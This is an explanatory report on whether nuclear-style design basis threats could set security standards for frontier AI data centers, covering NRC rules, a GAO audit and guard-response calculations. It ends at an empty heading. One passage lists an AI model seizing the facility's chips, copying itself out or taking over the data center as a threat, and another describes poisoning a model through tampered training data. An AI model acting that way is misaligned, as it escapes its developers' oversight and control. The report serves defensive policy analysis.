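# A design basis threat as the security standard for frontier AI compute facilities

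## What a design basis threat is

A design basis threat, or DBT, is an official description of the attacker that a site's security must be able to defeat. The term comes from nuclear regulation. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, writes the description, and the companies that hold the licences (the licensees) must maintain a defence that would defeat the attacker it describes. The NRC's glossary entry, *Design-basis threat (DBT)*, defines the term as a description of the "type, composition, and capabilities" of an adversary.

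DBTs have been part of the NRC's regulations since 1979, and the NRC says licensees must defend against them "with high assurance". Other countries also use DBTs. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* is a step-by-step guide for governments that covers both computer and physical security. Whether a DBT could also serve as the security standard for the largest AI data centers is a newer and mostly unanswered question.

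### Designing to a stated load

The phrase derives from structural engineering. Before an engineer designs a flood wall, someone picks the flood it must withstand, such as one with a one-in-a-hundred chance of arriving in any given year. The engineer then builds the wall to hold against that flood with some margin. Everyone involved knows in advance that a bigger flood may come over the top. The choice of flood determines both how much concrete the wall needs and how much risk the town still faces.

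A DBT specifies an attacker instead of a flood. The regulator has to decide "how much physical protection is enough", as the NRC's *Threat Assessment* puts it, and under a DBT, protection is enough if it can defeat the specified attacker. A larger or better-equipped force might get through, but the licensee would not have broken any rule by failing to stop it.

The comparison with floods is imperfect because attackers study the defences, and there have been too few attacks on nuclear plants to estimate their frequency the way hydrologists estimate a flood's from river records. So the NRC relies on intelligence and judgement. It calls its sabotage DBT a "reasonable hypothetical threat", which is about right, since the DBT is a decision about what to require of licensees rather than a forecast. Agency staff reassess the threat every 12 months and report to the commissioners, and they must report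 immediately if new information casts doubt on the DBT. Most of that analysis is not public.

### Listing controls or naming an attacker

Many security rules instead list controls, such as a fence of a certain height, encryption of a certain kind, or a background check for certain jobs. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares such prescriptive rules with rules that set an outcome and leave the means to the site. Lists are clear and easy to enforce. One security manager told the researchers that the rules for handling classified information were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. But lists also encourage firms to tick boxes and assume that they are now secure, and lists fit badly where sites differ. The study gives the example of a university building that houses dangerous chemicals,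 where controlling the building's doors well would make more sense than fencing an open campus. Outcome rules handle that case better, but somebody has to judge whether each site's plan is good enough, and two inspectors may well disagree.

A DBT is an outcome rule, but it is more specific than most. A rule such as "secure the perimeter" leaves the attacker undefined. A DBT might specify, as a hypothetical example, five trained people with rifles and one accomplice on the staff. The site and its inspector can then debate whether the defenses would stop that group, and they can test the defenses with mock attacks, as the NRC does. Regulators often combine outcome rules with lists of required controls, so a site with a DBT may also have to follow such a list.

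### The two nuclear threats

The NRC keeps two DBTs, because there are two things it wants to prevent.

One is radiological sabotage. Varnado (2011), in *U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements*, a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, defines this as a deliberate act against a plant or transport that could endanger public health and safety through radiation. The other is the theft or diversion of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. (Diversion here means that people with legitimate access siphon the material off.)

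Nuclear power plants face the sabotage threat. A reactor holds a great deal of radioactivity, but ordinary power-plant fuel contains too little uranium-235 to make a bomb without further enrichment. The theft threat comes in at fuel cycle facilities, the plants that process or make nuclear fuel, if they use or store what regulators call a Category I quantity. Varnado gives the formula:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

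A site therefore falls into the category if it has at least two kilograms of plutonium or five kilograms of uranium-235. In practice, the DBT requirement covers these fuel facilities and the power plants, and other licensees follow lighter rules.

The distinction between theft and sabotage affects how a site defends itself. Thieves have to leave with the material, so guards have a second chance to stop them on the way out, whereas saboteurs only have to reach the right equipment.

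### What an AI facility has to lose

A frontier compute facility is a data center with enough AI chips to train or run the most capable models. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), developers of these models use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects a single training cluster to need as much as 5 gigawatts of power, the output of several nuclear plants.

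The most portable thing of value inside the facility is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers, at enormous expense, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND called the weights an AI organisation's "crown jewels" in its 2024 report, which set out the attacker classes and security levels now common in this field.

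Theft of the weights is the harm that gets the most attention. A developer that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, ban users and withdraw the model. None of these controls apply to a thief with a copy, who, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, also lacks the legal and commercial reasons that developers have to behave carefully. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove the safeguards and share the unrestricted version. Unlike stolen plutonium, copied weights leave no gap in an inventory, because the original stays where it was. They can also be sent out over a network without anyone passing a gate, and police can't be sure of having recovered the last copy. However, the files run to terabytes, so, as IAPS notes, nobody can memorise them and smuggling them out unnoticed is hard.

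Sabotage means disabling the facility or wrecking a training run. Iran's security chief has warned that the country would strike AI data centers if its war with the United States resumed (Warwick 2026, *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers, disgruntled US residents send addresses*). A ruined data center releases no radiation, and the first losses fall on its owner and customers, but how far they would spread is uncertain. An industry source in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* found it hard to tell how many services would stop working if an AI data center went down. The number presumably grows as hospitals, banks and armed forces come to rely on AI.

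Tampering with a model has no good nuclear counterpart. An attacker alters the training data, or the copies of the model that developers save during a long training run, so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), counts such poisoning among the main dangers at training sites. The facility keeps running normally and the model may pass its tests, so the damage appears only later, wherever people use the model.

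The last of the four items is seizure of computing capacity, in which an intruder, or possibly an AI model running in the facility, takes control of the chips and uses them for its own ends. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the possibility of a model doing this, and its speaker wants containment strong enough to keep a model from copying itself out or taking over the data center. This item is the least developed of the four, and the nuclear analogy fits it least well because uranium cannot try to take control of a plant.

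The weight these harms deserve is open to dispute. Mitch and colleagues concede that security lapses at AI companies have little precedent for causing wide harm to society, and that the case for strict rules therefore rests on expectations about future models. Nuclear regulators have a stronger basis for their rules because the physics of a radiation release is well understood.

### Why the idea appeals

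For anyone drafting a licence for AI clusters, the main attraction of a DBT is that it sets a single standard for guards, computer security and staff vetting. At an ordinary company, these belong to different departments, which buy different services and answer to different auditors. An attacker who wants the weights can target whichever is weakest. Bribing a technician may be cheaper than breaking the encryption, in which case spending more on encryption adds little protection. Once the regulator has described one attacker, with a stated level of hacking skill, number of people on the ground and amount of inside help, every department has to plan for the same attack. A site that has spent heavily on fences and neglected vetting then has a visible gap in its plan. The nuclear version already works this way. The attacker on Varnado's slides may combine an armed assault with inside help, and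 the slides also list cyber attack.

AI companies have no such common measure. FAI's survey of the most widely used security standards concluded that none was written with AI training in mind, so operators either treat their sites as ordinary data centers or improvise. Part of the trouble is that many standard controls inspect traffic entering and leaving a building, while the great bulk of the traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, at volumes that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle. Mitch and colleagues also note that the published security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a variety of outside standards. According to a 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, neither the data centers nor the AI companies could keep a state-level attacker from stealing model weights.

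A DBT would also fit into several proposals, each of which would eventually need a statement of how much security is enough. The campaign group ControlAI wants a three-tier licensing system for AI above certain thresholds of computing power. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tightening cyber, physical and personnel security in stages as models improve, and having auditors check the largest data centers.

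### An analogy and not a policy

The idea of a design basis threat (DBT) for AI facilities is for now an analogy. No regulator is known to have issued a threat statement, the text that sets out a DBT, for these facilities, and no published proposal seems to apply the term "design basis threat" to an AI cluster.

One reason may be that nuclear security experts and AI developers rarely meet. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, brought the two groups together and remarked on how little contact they had had before. Their subject was how AI models might help someone attack a nuclear site, not how nuclear security practice might help protect AI facilities.

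The nearest thing to a threat statement for AI is a voluntary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from the leading AI companies. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels. Like a DBT, the draft begins by describing the attacker, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. It then sets requirements for networks, buildings, chips, staff and suppliers. Because these requirements are controls, added to an existing catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, the draft falls somewhere between a DBT and a list of prescribed controls.

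IAPS had complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. NIST has since drafted *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a first step toward official guidance that private operators may use or ignore. The threats that the law firm Wiley highlights from the draft in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* are methods of attack, such as poisoned data sets and tampered supply chains. A list of methods is useful to an engineer, but it does not specify how skilled or well funded an attacker the site has to stop. In *After Mythos*, IAPS has urged the White House to speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

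People who write about AI security already disagree about which attacker to plan for, though they don't call it a DBT, and the choice greatly affects a facility's design and cost. Thiergart and colleagues plan for the most capable states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would have companies defend against terrorists and insiders, but not against the strongest states.

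Some security engineers would object to starting with an attacker. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides on securing an AI data center against a nation-state, puts goals and losses first and confines threat-first thinking to tactics. The concern is fair, since a team that starts from an imagined attacker can easily overlook a loss that this attacker would not cause. But the NRC's practice is closer to this advice than the name "design basis threat" suggests. It has two DBTs because it started from two losses, a release of radiation and missing bomb material. A regulator for AI would have to start from losses too, and with four harms to cover, it might well need to describe more than one attacker.

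## How the nuclear regulator describes the attacker

The NRC publicly describes its attackers in about a page of the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 73.1. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* (2026), gives the text in force on 10 June 2026. The section describes one attacker who intends sabotage and another who intends theft. It leaves out the number of people, their exact weapons and the size of their bomb, which are in documents that the public can't read.

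### The attacker in the public rule

The sabotage version begins by requiring a licensee to plan for a "determined violent external assault", an attack by stealth, and deception, including diversions. The attackers can operate in each of four ways: as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several entry points, as a mix of groups and lone individuals, or as individuals who all come in separately. The licensee must prepare for all four, so a plant that masses its guards at the main gate might stop any single team there and still fall short.

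The regulator assumes that the attackers are well trained, have military skills, and are "willing to kill or be killed". It also assumes they know enough about the plant to identify the equipment or locations that a successful attack requires. This makes the guards' job harder, because attackers who expect to die don't need an escape route and won't be deterred by the prospect of capture. The licensee also can't rely on attackers having trouble finding their targets.

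The attackers have inside help, which may be active, passive or both. An active insider might open doors, disable alarms or join in the violence, while a passive one only supplies information. The rule also lists "an internal threat" separately, without further explanation. This presumably covers an employee who acts without an outside team.

Under the rule, the attackers have "suitable weapons", including hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and good long-range accuracy. They can carry explosives and incapacitating agents to get in or to destroy parts of the plant and its security system. They have land and water vehicles to bring them close to the vital areas, the parts of a plant with equipment whose failure could expose the public to radiation. They can also use vehicle bombs that arrive by land or by water, and either kind may coincide with an assault by the rest of the force.

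The last item reads, in full, "a cyber attack". The rule describes the physical attacker's modes of operation, training, motivation and equipment, but not the hacker's skill, resources or access. The NRC's separate cybersecurity rule doesn't add these details, because it requires plants to protect their networks against cyber attacks up to and including the DBT in 73.1, and so relies on the same three-word entry. Anyone using the public text as a model for another industry would find a usable outline of an armed assault but almost nothing on hacking.

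Some licensees are exempt from parts of the list. For example, companies that store spent fuel under the general licence that comes with a reactor licence do not have to plan for the waterborne bomb.

### Why the theft version is stricter

The theft version is nearly identical, except that the attackers want to take a Category I quantity of bomb-usable material. The only other noticeable difference is that the vehicles in the sabotage version carry people close to vital areas, while those in the theft version have no stated destination.

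The NRC's DBT for theft is more demanding than its DBT for power plants, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. NRC officials explained to the auditors that stolen bomb material could do far more harm than sabotage at a power plant, and that thieves need greater capabilities because they also have to get out again. NRC staff therefore recommended some weapons for the theft DBT that they had dropped from the one for power plants. The public texts don't show these differences and suggest that the NRC expects much the same force at both kinds of site.

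### The unpublished half

The NRC keeps specifics such as the attacker's weapons and ammunition in what it calls adversary characteristics documents, which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. Some of the content is classified. The rest is Safeguards Information, a legal category for unclassified material whose release could make sabotage or theft significantly more likely.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that accompanied the last full revision, explains that the public rule is the DBT that is legally binding on licensees, and the adversary characteristics documents are guidance on how to comply with it. The NRC can therefore update the documents after a threat review without amending the regulation, as long as the new details fit within the rule's wording.

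That wording gives the NRC a lot of discretion. Before 2007, the rule covered weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatics, which made automatics the upper limit. The revision shortened the phrase to "including", so automatics became an example and the NRC could add heavier weapons without consulting the public again.

The best argument for keeping the details of the DBT secret is that plants design their defences around it. Their ability to stop an attack therefore depends, as GAO observed, on how closely the attack resembles the DBT. If the NRC published the number of attackers, terrorists would know how large a force the plants had prepared for. Because the same DBT applies to every power plant, a leak would affect all of them at once.

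Because the NRC keeps the size of the attacking force secret, outsiders can't judge whether the threat is severe enough. When the NRC invited comments on its last revision, it received 919. Several objected that plants did not have to defend against as many attackers as the 19 who carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001. The NRC replied that official sources disagreed on how to count them. One US government report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI treated the attacks as one act by four coordinated teams. The NRC added that it had done a significant statistical analysis to set the size of the force, but couldn't disclose the result. Its reply may have been sound, but readers couldn't tell whether the chosen number was close to 19 or far below it.

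Oversight therefore falls to people with clearances. GAO wrote public and classified versions of its audit, and its staff could examine the NRC's internal recommendations. But they could not discuss the details of the DBT with the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group whose views on plant security they had sought. GAO also noted that secrecy had made it hard for the NRC to calm public concern. This oversight is better than none, but it depends on somebody in Congress asking for it, and the audit appeared three years after the decision it examined.

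### How the description grew

The DBTs entered the regulations in 1979. According to GAO's summary, the older public version described several well-trained attackers who carried their own weapons and equipment and had help from a knowledgeable insider.

In 1993, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with a vehicle bomb, and a driver forced a vehicle into a nuclear power plant site. The NRC responded with the first major change to the DBT, adding a vehicle bomb. The text referred to four-wheel drive until 2007.

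After September 11, the NRC moved faster and less openly. On 29 April 2003 it ordered power plants and Category I fuel facilities to defend against more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. It had consulted government agencies and the industry, but the details of the orders were Safeguards Information, which is withheld from the public. Licensees had a year to submit new security plans and another six months to carry them out. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, put the cost of all security improvements since the attacks at more than $1.2 billion as of June 2004.

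Outside groups wanted the NRC to go further. In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned for a DBT that would cover the capabilities seen on September 11 with a margin of safety. Congress stepped in a year later. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 told the NRC to revise the DBTs through a formal rulemaking, and to consider twelve factors as it did so:

- the events of September 11
- physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats
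- attacks by several coordinated teams with many members
- help from several employees
- suicide attacks
- threats from the water and the air
- large explosives and modern weapons
- attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a facility operates
- fires, especially long ones
- attacks by large teams on shipments of spent fuel
- planning to protect the public after an attack
- theft or diversion of nuclear material

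The NRC maintained that the legal requirement to "consider" each factor meant it had to think about each one, but did not have to write each one into the rule. Some commenters argued that it had not even considered them all, because it put off final decisions on some factors until after the comment period. The NRC disagreed, pointing out that its proposal had listed all twelve and asked for comments on them.

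Several of the twelve factors shaped the rule's text. The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed the changes in the NRC's proposal, including attackers who work in multiple teams and are willing to die, the use of boats and a wider range of land vehicles, and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with another assault. The proposal also made the insider threat "more flexible in scope". The current rule therefore mentions inside assistance without saying how many insiders, although Congress had specifically raised the possibility of several. The NRC left attack from the air out of the final version but added cyber attack, citing the twelve factors, public comments, and intelligence and law enforcement information.

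The final rule came out in March 2007, two months before the deadline. It largely turned the 2003 orders into general regulation, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2005) had said it would when it proposed the change. By the time the public could comment, plants had already been defending against the new attacker for about a year. An agency facing an urgent threat has good reason to act first and consult later, but the consultation was then mostly about wording, because the NRC had already made the expensive decisions and the companies had spent the money.

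### From intelligence report to requirement

The NRC has reviewed the threat regularly since 1979. At the time of GAO's audit, its staff normally reported to the commissioners twice a year. The staff read what intelligence and law enforcement agencies send them but do not gather intelligence themselves. They look for capabilities that terrorists have shown somewhere in the world and might use against an American plant.

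In 1999 the regulator's staff began to develop a method for screening capabilities that might be added to the design basis threat (DBT). They first discard anything already in the DBT and anything that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining capability, they ask what kind of group has used it and whether that was in a stable country or one in a civil war, where attackers would find it easier to organise and move weapons. They look at how often groups have used it and whether it is for sale on the open or black market. They also consider the target, because a weapon that worked against a lightly guarded theatre may be less useful against a nuclear plant. The staff then decide whether to recommend adding the capability, and the commissioners vote.

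The method makes the judgements more consistent, but it can't replace missing evidence. Intelligence about nuclear plants is scarce, so in 2003 the staff based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells worldwide. They rejected a larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to attract attention before attacking. They also reasoned that several cells, as on September 11, would not necessarily all attack the same plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information that contradicted this, but they stressed how uncertain it was. The staff based the vehicle bomb on past bombings, including the one in Oklahoma City in 1995, which was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT.

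### GAO's audit of the 2003 threat

GAO found the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined", but was troubled by how the threat changed between the staff's early drafts and the version the commissioners approved in April 2003. That January, the staff had sent a draft to the industry and to federal and state bodies, then collected comments while still analysing the intelligence.

| Characteristic | Staff position | Industry objection | Approved version |
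|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Within the range of most known terrorist cells | Not among NEI's main objections | As the staff recommended |
| Vehicle bomb | A larger bomb in the January draft, a smaller one in the final recommendation | Bombs that big are rare, police would probably spot one, and some sites lack the land to keep it at a distance | The smaller bomb, at the size NEI had proposed |
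| Weapons | A longer list, from which the staff later removed several items | One would make existing ballistic shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first | The staff's shortened list, minus two more weapons |
| Inside help | Active or passive | Defending against a violent insider would cost $2 million to $8 million per site, plus $5 million a year | Active or passive, but a staff reliability program can reduce the likelihood of an active insider |
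| Weight carried by each attacker | A limit based on the trade-off between load and speed | Not among NEI's main objections | A lower limit |

NRC officials told GAO's auditors that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO was unconvinced, writing that the staff had made changes the industry recommended "even though the intelligence information had not changed", and that the process had at least created the appearance of industry influence.

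The vehicle bomb is the hardest case for the NRC to explain, because the staff settled on the size NEI had suggested. The staff also had a separate reason, that terrorists had rarely used bombs as big as the one in the draft. But the staff kept the active insider in their recommendation despite NEI's protests, along with one weapon that had been a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. The industry therefore influenced the threat, or at least appeared to, but didn't dictate it. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* called GAO's report "shocking" and said it detailed "inappropriate influence". GAO itself concluded only that the process raised the possibility of such influence.

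The commissioners then made their own cuts, including that long-established terrorist weapon. The staff had a fairly strong case for the two weapons the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for leaving them out. In a written vote, one commissioner said the weapons were characteristic of an enemy of the United States, and plants don't have to defend against attacks by such enemies. Another agreed that the weapons' use had become more likely but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope.

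One commissioner favoured requiring sites to defend against the larger vehicle bomb and suggested exempting those that lacked the space to do so, but this did not win a majority. Exempting those sites seems better than lowering the standard for everyone.

The commissioners also clarified that a plant has to keep attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. It doesn't strictly have to "defeat" them, since that might require offensive tactics that private guards can't legally use.

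A comparison with the Department of Energy (DOE) supports GAO's view that both intelligence and policy shaped the NRC's DBT. DOE has its own DBT for sites where saboteurs could release radiation. Its officials used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers, but they included weapons that the NRC staff had considered and dropped. Adding those weapons to the NRC's DBT would have forced power plants to take substantial further measures.

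GAO wanted the NRC to assess what terrorists can do separately from what private guards can handle, though it did not object to the commissioners considering the guards' limits. It therefore recommended that an office other than the threat assessment section collect the industry's views. It also asked the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for deciding which threats are unreasonable for a private force to face.

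The NRC neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. In a reply of February 2006, its executive director for operations, Luis Reyes, wrote that the agency had deliberately combined intelligence analysis with consultation to move quickly after September 11, and had since gone back to doing one after the other. He denied that the agency had acted arbitrarily and argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement. The explanation about speed is plausible, but the argument about criteria is weaker, because GAO had asked only for general criteria and the voting record showed that individual commissioners had relied on different ones.

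The NRC changed its procedure. GAO later recorded that the threat staff would first give senior managers their own assessment, and that another branch would initially evaluate the industry's comments. This largely addresses the first recommendation. A cost objection can still lower the requirement, but by then managers have seen the staff's view of the threat.

### The proposed rule of June 2026

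On 26 June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of its security rules (91 FR 38928). The proposal carries out Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump directed the agency in May 2025 to cut unnecessary burdens and focus on credible risks. In the press release *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, Chairman Ho Nieh said that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

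The notice's long discussion of physical security describes no change to the attacker's attributes in 73.1, and the draft text for power plants still requires protection against the sabotage threat stated in that section. The discussion of definitions covers "physical barrier", "contraband" and a new entry for "target set", but does not mention radiological sabotage.

The proposal would change the outcome that guards must prevent. Currently, a power plant must protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, it would have to prevent any release of radioactive material large enough to exceed dose values that the NRC already uses in licensing. The new standard is broader in that it covers releases from any source, but it could also be more lenient, because a damaged core may not cause a large release if the barriers around it hold. The NRC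 proposes the change because some new reactor designs have no conventional core. It says existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to do what they do now.

The attacker would also gain a new function. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause the harm in question. The proposal adds the idea of an "achievable" target set, which the DBT attacker is capable of destroying or disabling, and whose loss would irreversibly lead to an excessive release that nobody could head off in time. There would be three possible results:

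- A plant with no achievable target sets, even without counting on guards, alarms or operators, would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule.
- A plant that has none only because of such active measures would have to make sure that those measures work when needed.
- A plant that has some would remain under the full rule.

The DBT would help determine whether a plant needs armed guards at all, as well as how strong they must be. If the unpublished adversary characteristics documents understate what attackers can carry or do, a plant could qualify for the exemption when it shouldn't, and outsiders would have no way to check.

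Spent fuel stores could stop planning for the DBT and switch to a lighter set of rules if they sit outside an operating reactor's protected area, or at a closed reactor whose fuel is all in dry storage. The NRC considers this appropriate because fuel in sealed casks poses less risk than a running reactor.

"Reasonable assurance" would replace "high assurance" throughout the security rules. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean functionally the same thing, so by the NRC's account the change would not lower the standard.

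The proposal would also relax the protection of Safeguards Information. Licensees could view it on networked computers under certain controls, and could discuss it over commercial encrypted systems without NRC approval for each one. Among its reasons, the NRC cites the DBT's focus on non-state attackers. Its assumption about who might attack a plant therefore also affects how carefully licensees must guard the details of that assumption, which a foreign intelligence service might well want to read.

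The NRC estimates that the rule would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The lower figure discounts the forecast savings at 7 percent a year and the higher figure at 3 percent, so the range does not reflect uncertainty about the forecast. Nearly all the savings would go to the industry, with $3.4 million to $6.7 million going to the NRC. The estimate covers the whole package, including drug testing, fatigue rules and the handling of classified information, so it does not isolate the effect of the physical security changes. The notice's summary of costs and benefits does not quantify any change in the risk of a successful attack.

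The main question is whether plants would be equally safe with fewer prescribed measures. The NRC bases its case partly on the record of existing plants, whose training programs it calls mature, so it would require fewer exercises. That reasoning doesn't obviously apply to new reactors, which have no such record. The NRC acknowledges the problem and asks in the notice whether it should limit who can use the relaxed requirements.

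Comments on the proposed security rule were originally due by 27 July 2026, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended the deadline (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). The rule was apparently still a proposal on 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on the use of government test data in licensing, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the executive order. If the security rule becomes final, existing plants that comply with the current requirements could keep their present security programs.

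## From the described attacker to guards, barriers and computer security

Once the NRC has described the attacker, each licensee must work out how to stop that attacker at its own site. Varnado lists three plans the licensee must submit, covering physical protection, incident response, and computer security. The method behind the physical plan dates from the 1970s, when security specialists borrowed a routine from systems engineering: set an objective, design a system to meet it, test the system, and revise it until it passes. Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues (2025) describe the current version in *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process*, a joint report by Sandia National Laboratories and the NRC's research office.

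### What the attackers would have to destroy

Reactors have backups, so wrecking one pump will seldom cause a release of radiation. Engineers therefore look for target sets, the smallest combinations of losses that would probably cause one. Suppose, in a much simplified reactor, that either of two pumps can cool the core and both draw power from one switchboard. The two pumps together are one target set, and the switchboard alone is another. The guards can still succeed after losing one pump, as long as they protect the switchboard.

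Real plants have many target sets. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, points out that the designers of today's US plants did not have sabotage in mind, which leaves more for the guards to do.

Analysts already use the DBT at this stage. They can drop a target if the DBT attackers could not breach its barriers. But they have to include routes through highly radioactive rooms, because a dose that makes these attackers ill a week later won't deter them. At a fuel facility that holds bomb-usable material, analysts also consider how heavy the containers are, whether opening one takes special tools, and how often staff move the material.

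The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* records 22 reviews of target sets at power plants in 2025, none of which led to a finding.

### Areas, alarms, barriers and guards

The licensee then arranges the site in rings around the targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) describes three zones. The outermost is a buffer called the owner-controlled area. The protected area is inside it and is open only to some employees and monitored visitors. The vital areas hold the most important equipment and have further barriers and stricter limits on access.

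Sensors and cameras monitor the boundaries, but detection requires more than a tripped sensor. Byrum and colleagues calculate the probability of detection by multiplying three probabilities: that the sensor picks up the intruder, that its signal reaches an operator, and that the operator correctly judges what caused it. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96, the result is about 0.90.

Barriers delay attackers for a time that depends on the attackers' tools and tactics. In the report's illustrative data, a chain-link fence delays them for 10 seconds and a reinforced concrete wall for two minutes. Analysts also convert the distance attackers must cover into seconds and add those seconds to the delay.

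Guards also need time to respond. In the illustrative data, assessing the alarm and passing it on takes 53 seconds. A guard then needs another 140 seconds to put on equipment, reach the assigned position and ready a weapon. Both times are 75th percentiles, so each step would take longer in about a quarter of responses.

NRC rules require at least ten armed responders inside a power plant's protected area at all times. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service thought ten was too few, and the industry replied that sites averaged about 75 security staff. But those 75 were spread over several shifts, so the number on duty at once was closer to the required ten than the average suggests. Byrum and colleagues advise analysts to plan around the minimum staffing level because the number of extra guards varies from day to day.

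### Why a late alarm is worth little

The defence depends on the guards stopping the attackers in time once the alarm gets through. A thick outer wall is of little use if nobody notices the attackers breaking through it, because the guards won't have started moving. The critical detection point is security engineers' term for the last place on a route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. Sensible attackers would try to stay hidden until they reach it and then move as fast as they can.

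*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978), written for the NRC, gives an example of this using EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), a method simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. A saboteur climbs a fence, crosses a yard, breaks through an outer and an inner door, and reaches a vital component. A camera in the yard has a 30 percent chance of detecting the saboteur, and sensors on the two doors each have a 97 percent chance. The guards need about four minutes to arrive.

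Even with such good door sensors, the chance of interrupting the saboteur is only 0.35. The saboteur needs 3.6 more minutes after getting through the outer door, so guards who set out at that point will usually be late. With the two door sensors alone, the chance would be only 0.11. Improving the camera's detection rate to 80 percent raises the overall chance to 0.75. Halving the guards' response time instead raises it to 0.91, because the outer door's alarm then comes early enough to be useful.

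### The effectiveness formula

Sandia's standard measure of a site's physical security is:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Interruption means that enough guards arrive, before the attackers have finished, to make them stop and fight. Neutralization means that the guards then kill or capture the attackers or drive them off. For a route with one sensor, Bennett and Sasser calculate the first term as:

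probability of interruption = detection × communication × chance that the guards arrive first

The calculation treats the attackers' time and the guards' time as independent and normally distributed. The chance that the guards arrive first depends on their average lead over the attackers, divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the two times.

Take an invented site where the attackers need 240 seconds after detection, with a standard deviation of 72, and the guards need 180 seconds, with a standard deviation of 54. Both standard deviations are 30 percent of the average, which is about the proportion used in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a classroom exercise. On average, the guards have 60 seconds to spare. The combined standard deviation is √(72² + 54²) = 90 seconds, so their margin is two-thirds of a standard deviation, which gives them a 0.748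 chance of arriving first. If detection is 0.9, communication 0.95 and neutralization 0.85, then:

effectiveness = 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.748 × 0.85 ≈ 0.54

The site would stop this attack slightly more than half the time. Its owner could try several improvements, again with standard deviations at 30 percent of the average:

| Change | Attackers' time after detection | Guards' time | Guards arrive first | Effectiveness |
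|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 s | 180 s | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| A two-minute barrier in front of the sensor | 240 s | 180 s | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| The same barrier behind the sensor | 360 s | 180 s | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Guards one minute faster | 240 s | 120 s | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The barrier in front of the sensor adds no useful delay, because the attackers get through it before the sensor detects them. Making the guards a minute faster helps as much as adding two minutes of delay, since either change would leave the attackers needing twice as long as the guards.

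Even if the guards always arrived first, effectiveness would be only 0.73, because alarms and radios can still fail and guards can lose gunfights. Past a certain point, the owner should therefore spend on something other than walls. Extra sensors also reach a limit in the classroom exercise. Faster guards raise the chance of interruption from 0.54 to 0.88, and two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 0.99, after which an additional fence sensor makes no difference to the figure.

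### What the formula leaves out

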